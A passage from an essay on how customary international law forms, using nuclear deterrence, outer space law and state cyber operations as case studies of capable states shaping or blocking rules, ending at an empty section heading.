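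Shi also argued that deterrence was an instrument of policy with no legal significance for custom, and that law should regulate policy rather than the reverse. This argument is less persuasive because most state practice begins as policy, and the nuclear states had attached an explicit legal claim to theirs. If a court could ignore such conduct because governments had political reasons for it, very little practice would count toward custom.

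In his dissent from the International Court of Justice opinion, Judge Weeramantry applied to states a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A government that did not know whether it would have nuclear weapons could hardly accept a rule that let others annihilate it, and still less if the rules also denied it the weapon. This is a serious argument about whether such a law would be fair, but it does not show that states have made a different law. Weeramantry also had arguments from the existing laws of war.

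In his dissent from the same International Court of Justice opinion, Judge Shahabuddeen held that nuclear weapons affected all states equally. He also pointed out that the nuclear states and their allies were numerous enough to block a new rule, as was the non-nuclear majority. If no law prohibited the effects of a nuclear explosion in 1945, the nuclear states and their allies would have prevented a ban from forming, and there would still be none. If the laws of war already prohibited those effects, legalising them would have required a new permissive rule. The non-nuclear majority would have blocked that rule, and the prohibition would still be in force.

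On this analysis, fifty years of deterrence and protest did not change the law, so the outcome depends on what the law was when those years began. Shahabuddeen thought it already contained the prohibition. Schwebel agreed that the old principles covered new weapons, but did not accept that they ruled out every use. The two judges therefore disagreed far more about what the existing rules required than about who could block a new one.

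Shahabuddeen also thought the Martens Clause offered a way around the holders' objection. The clause, a provision of the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare, protects people in cases that no treaty covers, by reference to the "laws of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". If the clause is binding law, a court only has to determine what public conscience demands and does not have to prove a new *opinio juris*. As evidence of public conscience, Shahabuddeen cited the Assembly's resolutions, including one from 1983 that condemned nuclear war as contrary to human conscience and reason. One obvious objection is that judges would be turning public opinion into law. Shahabuddeen answered that states had already enacted the standard and that courts routinely apply open-ended standards.

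The lawyer Pranay Lekhi would go further and rebuild the theory of custom so that the interests of the community come before those of individual states. That would weaken the holders' position, but it is a proposal to change the test, and the nuclear states would have the same reasons to resist it as to resist a ban.

The judges also disagreed about what a government's silence implies. When the nuclear powers promised not to attack the members of Latin America's nuclear-free zone, several reserved the right to reconsider in certain circumstances, and no member objected. Schwebel took this silence as recognition that nuclear weapons were sometimes lawful. Shahabuddeen thought that inference risky, because many of the same governments had said at the UN that using nuclear weapons would be a crime. His view seems fairer, since a government that has stated its position clearly should not lose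 it by failing to repeat it on every occasion.

### Exempting a state or stopping the rule

Schwebel insisted that nuclear deterrence was not the practice of "a lone and secondary persistent objector". A persistent objector escapes a rule that binds everyone else. It works like this:

1. A practice is spreading, and states are beginning to treat it as law.
2. Before the rule has formed, one state objects clearly and lets other states know.
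3. That state keeps objecting when the matter comes up again.
4. The rule forms anyway, because the other states' practice and acceptance are general enough.
5. The rule binds the others but not the objector, for as long as it maintains its objection.

A state that starts objecting only after a rule has formed is still bound by it. On the usual view, objecting also does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, meaning one that permits no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide.

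The classic example is Norway. In its 1951 ruling on bays, the International Court of Justice added that a ten-mile limit could not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

Not everyone accepts that the doctrine exists. The American scholar Jonathan Charney found that state practice did not support it. Some members of the International Law Commission feared that it would become a privilege of the powerful, but the Commission kept it in its conclusions on custom. Nolte (2019), who sat on the Commission, defended that choice in *How to Identify Customary International Law?*, arguing that less powerful states were the objectors in the classic cases and that the doctrine makes custom easier to accept. Nuclear weapons would be an exception to that pattern, since the objectors include all five permanent members of the Security Council.

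A state that claims an exemption argues that a rule exists but does not bind it, whereas a state that claims to have vetoed the rule argues that it binds nobody. Governments can make both arguments, with one as a fallback for the other, and nuclear states have good reason to do so.

States that object to a rule may only exempt themselves from it, or they may stop it from forming, and no fixed number of objectors separates the two outcomes. One objector among 193 states would not stop a rule, but forty probably would. Between those numbers, the doctrine of specially affected states matters because it would allow a few objectors to stop a rule if it particularly affected them.

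### The 2017 prohibition treaty

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use these weapons. Members must also designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons programmes, according to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, so this provision has not yet been applied.

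As of November 2026, 101 of 197 states, including a few outside the UN, had signed or joined the treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. States that have only signed are not yet bound by it. The total passed half of all states in 2025, when Kyrgyzstan decided to join, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear ban treaty crosses majority threshold* (2025). The first review conference was due to end in New York on 4 December 2026 under the presidency of South Africa, which built and later dismantled nuclear weapons.

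On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they would never become parties to the treaty and that their legal obligations would not change. They also rejected any claim that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed in any way to its development. Russia and China joined them in a similar declaration in 2018, and India and Pakistan made statements of their own.

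This is close to a textbook case of persistent objection. The three governments objected publicly, clearly and before any rule could have formed, and they only have to keep objecting. But an objection protects only the state that makes it, so Israel and North Korea cannot rely on the others' objections.

The three countries also refuse to accept that the treaty contributes to custom at all. Although a government can decide what it accepts for itself, it cannot decide alone what the conduct of a hundred other states proves. The statement could stop a rule from forming, rather than just exempt the three countries from it, only if a rule required the support of specially affected states or each of those states had a veto.

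The treaty is not yet strong evidence of customary law. Its members go without nuclear weapons, but the treaty itself requires this, and so does the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 for nearly all of them.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, supporters argue that the treaty closes a "legal gap", because earlier treaty law did not expressly outlaw the weapons. They add that using the weapons would already break the laws of war. That position is coherent, and close to Shahabuddeen's, but conceding the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that custom already contained a specific ban.

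### 185 states against nine

The nine nuclear-armed states are Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026). Suppose that the other 184 UN members and the Holy See come to accept as law that nobody may use such weapons, while the nine object from the start and never stop objecting. Suppose also that the nine are the specially affected states, as the United States argued in 1995.

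| Claim about specially affected states | All nine object | Eight accept the ban and one still objects |
|---|---|---|
| Their support is necessary | No rule | A rule can form, and the last state may be exempt |
| Their practice has more weight | Depends how much more | A rule probably forms |
| Their support is sufficient | The claim does not settle the ban, but the nine might create a right to use the weapons | A rule can form in the ordinary way |
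| Each has a veto | No rule | No rule |

The claims of necessity and veto give the same answer as long as all nine nuclear-armed states oppose a ban, which may be why governments seldom separate them. The answers would differ if eight of the nine came to support a ban and North Korea did not. If each state has a veto, North Korea alone could then stop the ban from becoming binding on anyone. The United States would probably not welcome that result, even though it follows from the most extreme version of its own argument.

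The effect of giving the nine nuclear-armed states greater weight depends on how much more they count. If every state counts once, supporters of the ban have 95% of the total. Their share falls to 80% if each nuclear-armed state counts as five, to 67% if each counts as ten, and to below half if each counts as 21. No court calculates custom this way, and custom requires much more than a bare majority. But a court that gave the nine "greater weight" without saying how much could reach whichever result it preferred.

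If the practice of capability holders is sufficient to create a customary rule, the nine nuclear-armed states could create a right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence by all treating such use as lawful, even if 185 states objected. Even Schwebel did not go that far. Bin Cheng's condition that there be no effective opposition would prevent this, provided that the protests of 185 governments counted as effective.

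If no state has special status, a court could reasonably decide for or against a customary rule. Support from 185 of 194 states is about as broad as support ever gets, but the nine objectors are the only states currently able to break the rule, and custom is supposed to represent all the main interests at stake.

Actual opinion is much less lopsided. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 71% of states, or about 140, as supporters of the treaty. Of the roughly 57 that do not support it, only nine have nuclear weapons. Most of the others could accept a ban without dismantling any warheads of their own, but as long as they do not, the nuclear states do not need a special doctrine to block one.

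If those states did come to support a ban, the nine could either be exempt from it or have blocked it for everyone. The difference would have little effect at first, because the nine would be free of the ban either way. It would matter if one of the 185 later built a bomb. If the nine were exempt, the ban would still bind this tenth state, which had accepted it when it had no weapons to give up. If the nine had blocked the ban, the tenth state would be bound only by the general laws of war, as the nine are.

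## How fast custom can form: outer space

The nuclear states have opposed a specific ban on their weapons for decades, and no customary ban has formed. In outer space, the only two states with the technology wanted some rules. Within about six years of the first satellite, the UN had unanimously adopted a declaration, and within ten there was a treaty.

In 1965 Bin Cheng asked whether custom needs any time to form. Debates about "instant custom" usually start with his article, although he concluded that the UN's resolutions on space were not binding.

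### From Sputnik to a treaty

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which passed over most of the world's countries. A state controls the air above its territory, and foreign government aircraft need its permission to enter. The Soviet Union had not asked anyone's permission for Sputnik, and no government protested. The United States launched its own satellite in January 1958, also without asking permission, and again no government protested.

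Judge Lachs, who had chaired the UN subcommittee on space law, saw this as the origin of a customary rule. In his dissent in the 1969 North Sea cases, he pointed out that the launching states had not asked permission and other states had not protested. He thought freedom of movement in space had become law within a remarkably short time.

The American silence had another explanation, however. The United States was the government best placed to object to Sputnik, but it had a strong reason not to, because it was planning spy satellites that would have to fly over the Soviet Union. Days after the launch, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told President Eisenhower that the Soviets might have done the United States a good turn by establishing the freedom of space. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk 2025), a history based on 18 archives, describes how Washington also persuaded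 the head of the UN's civil aviation agency to keep space off its agenda.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first legal principles for space in December 1961, in resolution 1721. Under the resolution, international law applied in space, and every state could explore and use space and celestial bodies but none could appropriate them. Resolution 1962, adopted in December 1963, set out a longer Declaration of Legal Principles. It made states responsible for the space activities of their private companies and launching states liable for damage. Both resolutions passed unanimously.

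Cheng (1997) argues in *The 1967 Space Treaty* that the superpowers quickly accepted the ban on appropriation because neither knew which of them would reach the Moon first. The ban protected whichever lost the race from the other's territorial claims. The United States at first insisted on a resolution rather than a treaty, but by May 1966 it was worried enough about a Soviet landing to call for a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the text a little over seven months later.

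The Outer Space Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967. By then, Cheng says, "all the powers that mattered and more" had ratified it. Only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had launched a satellite. Much of the treaty repeated the 1963 Declaration. The most important addition was Article IV, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes.

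### Cheng's argument of 1965

Cheng put a question mark in his title, *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space: 'Instant' International Customary Law?* The argument is easier to assess in steps, which draw here on the account by Mejía-Lemos (2015), in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later*:

1. No authority stands above states to make law for them, so the binding force of international law ultimately rests on their own consent, recognition or acquiescence.
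2. Custom therefore has only one essential element, *opinio juris*. Practice is useful as evidence of what states accept as law, but it is not a separate requirement.
3. States can come to share a legal conviction very quickly. If that conviction is all custom needs, a customary rule can form at once.
4. A General Assembly resolution does not bind states by itself, but it can be evidence that they have come to share such a conviction.
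5. The resolutions on outer space did not provide that evidence, so their principles were not yet binding.

The last step depends on what governments meant by their votes. In resolution 1721 the Assembly commended its principles to states "for their guidance", and in the 1963 Declaration it said that states "should be guided" by them. This wording is weak for a statement of existing law. Cheng contrasted it with the wording of the Assembly's 1946 resolution on genocide, in which he thought states were declaring what the law was. He described the space principles as non-binding standards, but thought the ban on appropriation might become custom "in time" if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it.

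Someone could accept Cheng's method and still disagree with his conclusion. On 2 December 1963 the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, told the Assembly's First Committee that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it. The Soviet Union promised only to respect the principles, without saying that they were already law. But if an express statement of legal conviction is the best evidence of *opinio juris*, Stevenson's statement carries considerable weight.

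### Objections to instant custom

The International Law Commission's rejection of instant custom, in the 2018 United Nations commentaries, is mainly a disagreement with Cheng's second step, although it looks like an objection to his third. If practice is a separate requirement, custom needs time because states need time to act, but if practice is only evidence, there is no obvious reason to wait. Mejía-Lemos also considers the single element, rather than the speed, the core of Cheng's theory, and concludes that established practice does not support it. Cheng himself had relied on the two-element test in a 1960 article.

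Others object to using UN votes as evidence. *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* (Scharf 2014) collects five criticisms of instant custom. One is that the UN Charter only lets the General Assembly make recommendations. At the conference that founded the UN in 1945, the Philippines proposed giving the Assembly power to enact international law, and the other delegations overwhelmingly rejected the idea. This is a good objection to treating the Assembly as a legislature, but Cheng did not treat it as one. Another is that a single vote should not count as both practice and *opinio juris*. That doesn't affect Cheng's argument either, because it required only *opinio juris*.

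States may vote insincerely, which is a more serious problem. In 1962 the United States voted, as a compromise, for a resolution promising "appropriate" compensation for property that governments expropriate, although it believed the law required "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation. Stephen Schwebel, later the American judge in the nuclear weapons case, called this sort of agreement "fake consensus".

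The best argument for keeping practice as a separate requirement seems to be that it helps to detect such votes, because a state that does not mean what it said will probably act differently when the rule becomes inconvenient. The German jurist Bruno Simma compared custom made only from resolutions to a hothouse flower that may not survive outside.

The way the space resolutions were negotiated also casts doubt on what the votes meant. The UN space committee, which had 28 members by the end of 1961, decided by consensus, but van Eijk shows that this often meant only that the chair heard no objection. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 Declaration in secret and agreed to oppose amendments from other states. Stevenson nevertheless told the First Committee that the Declaration's drafters had worked by "public debate on a floodlit stage".

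India wanted to keep all military activity out of space and to require precautions against polluting it. In 1963 the two powers reduced the military ban to a mild reference in the preamble and dropped the pollution precautions. In July 1966 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, brought his own complete draft treaty, but a Lebanese colleague persuaded him not to submit it. Chad, one of three African states that joined the committee in 1961, attended none of its 1966 meetings on the treaty. Its ambassador to Washington had also been covering several UN bodies.

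The votes still have some value as evidence. A government can accept a rule as law even if others wrote it, and more than 110 states have since joined the 1967 treaty. India also eventually had some effect on that treaty, which includes a duty to avoid harmful contamination that was not in the Declaration. The American delegation favoured the Soviet wording of this duty partly to reassure non-aligned states. But a government's silence in that committee is poor evidence of what it believed the law to be, especially if its delegate was absent.

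### The best defence of fast custom

The case for Cheng's view is strongest where no law yet exists. The British scholar Maurice Mendelson, whom Scharf discusses, argued that when states as a whole solemnly declare how they intend to behave in such an area, they should be bound by that declaration.

Letting a resolution establish a rule before there is any practice has practical advantages. If states wait for practice when nobody has yet landed on the Moon, the first state to land may create the practice that suits it. A resolution lets the others state their position first. A rule is also more likely to be followed when the only states able to break it have voted for it and have their own reasons to want it, as was the case with the ban on appropriation in 1963.

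But Mendelson was describing what ought to bind states, and most states have not adopted his approach. According to Lee and Freeland (2003), the generally accepted view still requires both state practice and *opinio juris*.

Scharf offers a compromise in which custom can form quickly but not instantly. It still requires state practice, but less of it when technology or some great upheaval changes the world, in periods he calls "Grotian moments" after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. Space is one of his examples. Two states had made a few dozen flights, the states they passed over had not protested, and the unanimous 1963 Declaration then gave authoritative form to the new custom. Koroma (2011), then a judge of the International Court of Justice, took a different view in *The Development of International Law and the Peaceful Uses for Outer Space*, saying that the Declaration did not establish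 binding norms but was the basis for a future treaty.

They may both be partly right, because the Declaration contained several rules with different amounts of practice behind them. Freedom to orbit over other countries rested on six years of flights, but the ban on appropriating the Moon rested almost entirely on words, since no state could yet have occupied any of it. The first test of the ban came in 1969, when American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon and Congress declared that it was not a claim of sovereignty. By then the treaty already bound the United States, so its restraint proves little about custom. Space is therefore good evidence that custom can form within a few years, but much weaker evidence that it can form without practice.

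### The equatorial states claim an orbit

The first satellite reached geostationary orbit in 1964, after the UN had adopted its principles for outer space. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays above the same point on the ground, which makes it useful for broadcasting and telephone links. Satellites that are too close together interfere with one another, so good positions are scarce.

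In the Bogotá Declaration of 3 December 1976, eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above them as national territory. None of the eight could launch a satellite, though NASA had put one into that orbit for Indonesia five months earlier.

They argued that the orbit depended on the Earth's gravity and was therefore not part of outer space, which no treaty had defined. They also said that the industrialised powers had prepared the 1967 treaty for their own benefit, when developing countries lacked the scientific advice to see its flaws. The gravity argument was weak, because gravity also holds the Moon in orbit, but the archives now show that the complaint about the drafting was much stronger.

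Other states did not accept the equatorial states' claim, and operators kept placing satellites in the orbit without asking the countries below. If having a stake in the matter is enough to make a state specially affected, the equatorial states could fairly be called that, but this did not get their claim accepted.

The claim would have failed the ordinary test for custom even if every state counted equally, so the claimants' lack of rockets was not the only reason they lost. They were eight of the UN's 147 members at the time, and they wanted an exception to a rule that most others had accepted. Two of them, Ecuador and Uganda, had joined the treaty themselves. A developing country away from the equator had no reason to prefer eight owners of the orbit to none.

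The equatorial states and other developing countries did better when they asked for access instead of sovereignty. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite positions, has its own treaties. In 1982 its members agreed to take account of developing countries' needs and the "geographical situation of particular countries" in sharing the orbit. In 1988 they adopted a plan that reserved capacity for every member, including those with no satellites. Colombia's constitution still lists the country's segment of the orbit.

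Cheng recognised the underlying problem. A state may not appropriate an orbit, but an operator that stays in the same prime position by replacing each satellite when it wears out can be hard to distinguish from an owner.

### Who owns what a company mines

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not address whether a company may dig up lunar ice and sell it. In 2015 the US Congress gave Americans the right to own and sell the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates has one too. Defenders of these laws often compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own the fish it catches without owning the water.

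The United States has also tried to persuade other governments to accept this reading. In 2020 it launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for lunar exploration. The signatories affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a mission where operators give notice and coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. By December 2025, 59 countries had signed, according to *Governing Outer Space*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sandler, 2025). That is about three-tenths of the UN's membership.

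China and Russia have not signed the Accords. Both say that safety zones violate the ban on appropriation, and they are planning their own lunar research station. Sandler names Russia, but not China, as a state that regards extraction under national laws as appropriation in practice. Several developing countries share Russia's objection, or object that the Accords allow private extraction without requiring that the benefits be shared.

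Sandler doubts that the Accords have created custom, because they are voluntary and far from universally accepted. But their being voluntary counts less against custom than it seems to, because a government can state its view of the law in a document that creates no obligations, as 59 governments have done in the Accords. Their statement is better evidence of *opinio juris* than an ordinary promise to behave well.

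There is little practice to support a customary rule on commercial mining in space. NASA agreed in 2020 to buy small amounts of lunar soil from several companies, including the Japanese firm ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary. NASA meant the purchases partly as a precedent, but ispace's landers crashed in 2023 and 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the samples they brought back from the Moon, and other states did not seriously dispute this. That may support a rule about scientific samples, but it is much less clear that it supports one about commercial mining, which could exhaust the best deposits.

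The opposite reading has not gained broad acceptance either. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have put resource extraction under an international regime, but Koroma counted only 13 ratifications by 2011. The deadlock benefits states whose companies are able to mine, because those states can license the companies under their own laws while the dispute continues.

### A test ban that one tester has joined

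The Outer Space Treaty permits many weapons in space. Cheng pointed out that it reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, and complained that people often think it reserves all of space. In the space between these bodies, states may deploy weapons that are neither nuclear nor capable of mass destruction, including anti-satellite weapons. Koroma thought the treaty could be read to demilitarise space completely, because it refers to the interests of all countries. Cheng's reading is closer to the text and to what the military powers have done.

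Four states have destroyed a satellite of their own with a missile fired from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. These strikes can leave thousands of fragments in orbit that threaten every state's satellites. After a Russian test in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their spacecraft.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out any more destructive tests of this kind. In December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The four states that had destroyed satellites were divided:

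| State | Destroyed a satellite by missile | Vote in December 2022 | Joined the moratorium by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1985 and 2008 | For | Yes |
| China | 2007 | Against | No |
| India | 2019 | Abstained | No |
| Russia | 2021 | Against | No |

By the end of 2023, 37 states had joined the moratorium: the United States, the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, Costa Rica, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. China and Russia, which have long proposed a treaty against weapons in space, objected that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves.

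If a rule needs the support of most capability holders, this one clearly lacks it. More simply, it is not yet custom because its supporters have not said that the law requires it. The American promise was a voluntary commitment, and the Assembly asked states to make similar commitments without declaring that such tests were already illegal. The United States also gave up fairly little, since it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite and had more satellites to lose than anyone else. Most of the other states that made the commitment had never been able to carry out such a test.

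The resolution could still be the start of a rule. For that to happen, governments would have to begin describing destructive tests as unlawful, not merely irresponsible, and the other three testing states would have to stop opposing the idea. Widespread protests on legal grounds after a further test would be better evidence of a rule than another vote.

### Whether space law can still grow

Sandler concludes that neither treaties nor custom currently offers a workable way to make binding rules for space. The Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties with competing priorities, so amending it would require an implausibly broad bargain. Custom has not produced a coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding. Sandler thinks the major powers would probably reject a new customary rule that conflicted with their interests, even if scholars recognised it.

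The anti-satellite vote fits this assessment. Nearly everyone agrees that debris is dangerous, yet 155 votes created no legal duty. Mining fits it less well, because one side is slowly gathering laws, contracts and signatures that support its reading of the treaty. Custom could eventually form there if mining becomes common and the objectors drop their objections, but Russia's position gives little reason to expect that soon.

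Eight states challenged an existing rule in the Bogotá Declaration, but most states wanted to keep the rule and it survived, so the declaration doesn't show that custom was failing. The later bargain over orbital positions shows that states could still agree on binding rules about space after the main treaties, at least on a narrow technical subject and through an organisation they already used, the telecommunication union. But that was almost forty years ago, and Sandler considers any wider role for the union politically impossible.

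The assessment is therefore persuasive about new rules that divide the major powers, but too pessimistic if it means that custom no longer has any effect in space. States still rely on the freedom to orbit over one another's territory, and no major power claims to own the Moon. But the leading states now have a better idea than they did in the 1960s of who would gain from each proposed rule. In 1963 neither superpower could be sure whether a ban on appropriation would restrain itself or its rival.

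Sandler proposes a regular conference at which the treaty's parties would agree on what its terms mean, starting with issues such as debris and the supervision of private companies. This could turn existing agreement into law without a new treaty. But each interpretation would need consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could block any it disliked.

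## When states act in secret or stay silent: cyber operations

Anyone with the right equipment could track the first satellites, so other governments could accept them or protest. Cyber operations, in which states use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage targets in other countries, give governments much less to react to. The states that are best at these operations seldom admit to them, and the victims often keep quiet too.

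Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul (2014), in *The nature of international law cyber norms*, found a "near total void" of customary law specific to cyber activities. Twelve years later, it is still hard to name one such rule that states generally accept. Schmitt had also directed the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts gave their views on how existing international law applied to cyber operations. A NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia sponsored the manual, published in 2013, with a much longer second edition in 2017. It has no legal force, but governments and scholars use it constantly because states have published so little themselves.

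### Why secret conduct does not count

Other states must know about a practice before it can help form custom, though it need not be public. The International Law Commission explains this in the 2018 United Nations commentaries, saying it is difficult to see how confidential conduct could contribute. Governments cannot copy, accept or object to conduct they do not know about.

From 2007, for example, the US National Security Agency used a surveillance programme called PRISM to collect foreigners' communications from American internet companies. Most governments did not know about it, so six years of collection did nothing to establish a right to do it. In June 2013 newspapers published documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, and from then on the programme could count as state practice.

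But the governments that reacted did not make their legal views clear. Schmitt and Vihul note that Germany called such practices "completely unacceptable" and that France said it could not accept them from allies, but neither comment shows whether they thought the United States had broken international law. Brazil came closer when its president told the UN that intercepting communications disrespected national sovereignty. American officials mainly defended the programme as lawful under American law, which is not a claim about customary international law. The leak therefore made the practice public, but the reactions did not show the shared legal conviction needed for a rule permitting or banning it.

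A few close allies of the United States knew about some of this surveillance before 2013. The Commission does not say how many other states must know of a practice. Knowledge among a few intelligence partners should not be enough for a general rule, because all other states would be bound by something they had no chance to oppose.

Secrecy therefore makes it harder for capable states to change customary rules. These rules often change because some states openly depart from them and others come to accept the departure. A state that breaks a rule in secret cannot start this process, however often it does so. Restraint is equally hard to see. If a government decides on legal grounds not to disable a foreign hospital's network, its decision could support a ban on such attacks, but nobody outside the government is likely to hear of it. Outsiders are also unlikely to hear of decisions that AI companies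 do not publish.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 10, a state's failure to react can be evidence that it accepts a practice as lawful. The state must have known of the practice, or it should have known because the practice was so well publicised. It must also have had the time and ability to respond, and the circumstances must have called for a response, usually because the practice affected its rights or interests.

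Britain met all these conditions in its fishing dispute with Norway. Norway had published decrees that measured its coastal waters from straight lines between islands and headlands, which enclosed more sea than lines following the shore. British boats fished there, so Britain had good reason to object. In 1951 the International Court of Justice found that Britain had gone more than sixty years without contesting Norway's system, and counted this against Britain.

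The silence that followed Stuxnet is much harder to interpret. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. Most other governments said little about whether it was lawful. They knew about the sabotage and had plenty of time to comment, but it is doubtful that the circumstances required them to.

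Iran, as the victim, had an obvious reason to object. It is less clear whether other states had one, according to Danae Azaria (2026) in *State silence in international law*, an address to government legal advisers at the Council of Europe. All UN members have a legal interest in the ban on using force, but she argues that this does not oblige each of them to object every time a state offers a new excuse for force, because such a duty would make rules meant to protect everyone easier to erode. Government lawyers who answered her research project's anonymous questionnaire disagree about whether uninvolved states are expected to react.

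No government had made a legal claim about Stuxnet for others to accept, either. Azaria reads the case law to mean that silence counts as acceptance only when it responds to a claim about the law that is assertive, definite and consistently held, such as the one Norway made in its decrees.

The silence may also have a simpler explanation. Schmitt and Vihul suggest that some governments may have considered Stuxnet illegal but preferred it to an Israeli air strike on the same plant. In 2012 Shamoon, a virus that many people attributed to Iran, struck the computers of Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Schmitt and Vihul suggest that the response was also muted because governments may have worried about the economic effects of discussing the damage in public.

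Azaria's questionnaire listed eleven non-legal reasons why a government might stay silent, and the lawyers who answered had between them experienced all eleven. A government's silence may therefore have little to do with its view of the law. The answers do not show how common each reason is, because Azaria did not say how many lawyers replied, and none came from the Asian and Pacific group.

However, such reasons may not excuse a government's silence later. Azaria found that international courts have rarely accepted economic or political explanations for a failure to object. A small state that stays silent to protect its trade is fairly safe while the capable states deny or hide their operations. If one of them openly and repeatedly claimed a legal right to conduct them, silence would become much riskier.

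### How Schmitt and Vihul expected rules to form

Schmitt and Vihul assume that the ordinary rules of international law apply to cyber operations and are only harder to apply there. States could add new rules by treaty or custom, or interpret the existing ones to fit the new activity.

They thought treaties on cyber conflict were unlikely. States are reluctant to give up a weapon before they know how useful it will be. The states with the best tools are often also vulnerable to them, so different parts of the same government may want different rules. It would also be hard to check whether anyone was complying. Britain told the UN in 2013 that the field was "currently too immature" for binding agreements. The UN did adopt a cybercrime convention in December 2024, but it covers how states investigate and prosecute criminals and does not limit what states may do to one another.

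Custom faces other problems besides secrecy. Governments may avoid saying when a cyber operation would count as an armed attack, so that opponents cannot plan to stay just below that threshold. Officials who are not lawyers usually write the public statements. States may also behave well for practical reasons. Estonia tries to keep its networks free of botnets (groups of hijacked computers that attackers use together), but it does this for its own security, so its conduct does not help to create a rule.

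Schmitt and Vihul also rely on the doctrine of specially affected states, which they describe as states on which a rule would operate "with particular resonance". They say the United States qualifies because it is central to cyber activities and has developed military capacity in the field. They think a customary rule is very unlikely to emerge over the objection of a specially affected state. For the law of armed conflict, they say US opposition would make it difficult for a cyber rule to form, given the country's military strength and the number of conflicts it takes part in.

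This is a reasonable prediction, but it doesn't show that the law gives the United States a special power to block rules. A rule about cyber operations would also have particular resonance for Estonia, which suffered weeks of attacks on its banks, media and government websites in 2007. Estonia therefore also seems to qualify under Schmitt and Vihul's own definition.

Secrecy also makes it nearly impossible to show virtually uniform practice among the states most involved, which is the standard the United States demanded in comments that the UN General Assembly circulated in 2018. The states most involved in cyber operations hide most of what they do, so they could prevent a new restriction from forming without objecting to it.

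For these reasons, Schmitt and Vihul expected custom to matter mainly through new interpretations of old rules, with scholars having unusual influence over them. They had some reservations about this, since only states have the authority to make international law. Kubo Macak, another scholar of cyber law, also wanted states to take back the central role, and warned that others might exploit the vacuum if they did not.

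### Eleven operations after the manual

The most direct evidence on whether states were using the *Tallinn Manual* comes from *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* by Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany (2018). They examined what the states involved did and said about eleven cyber operations that took place after the manual's first edition. They looked for practice and *opinio juris* in the forms that the International Law Commission recognises, including failures to react, and compared the results with the manual's rules.

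One of their cases was a series of attacks that flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. American officials told the *New York Times* in January 2013 that Iran was responsible, but the Justice Department did not announce charges until March 2016, when it accused seven Iranians whom it linked to the Revolutionary Guard. The attorney general promised not to let anyone "sabotage American financial institutions", and a prosecutor said that these were no ordinary crimes. They blamed people working for a foreign state but treated the attacks as a matter for American criminal law, and their statements reveal almost nothing about what the United States thinks international law prohibits.

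Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and that states were not equally interested in making the law more certain. They also thought the growing need for a coordinated response to attacks might lead governments to view the rules more favourably.

The United States had sometimes kept secret even its criteria for assessing events in cyberspace. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, then the nominee to head US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that these criteria were classified. This secrecy kept other states from accepting or rejecting the US legal threshold. Rogers expected other countries to go on using different definitions of a use of force.

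The study's eleven cases cannot represent every cyber operation. They also include only operations that became public, often because the victim chose to speak, so the study probably underestimates how often states say nothing. A government that does not cite the *Tallinn Manual* may still agree with the relevant rule but see no advantage in saying so. The study is therefore good evidence that states were avoiding legal language, but weaker evidence of what they believed.

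States have continued to avoid legal accusations in some cases. In February 2020 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of attacking Georgian websites and broadcasters in an attempt to undermine Georgia's sovereignty. The mention of sovereignty did not make this a legal accusation, because Britain had already said that violating sovereignty was not, by itself, a breach of international law in cyberspace.

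### Eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum

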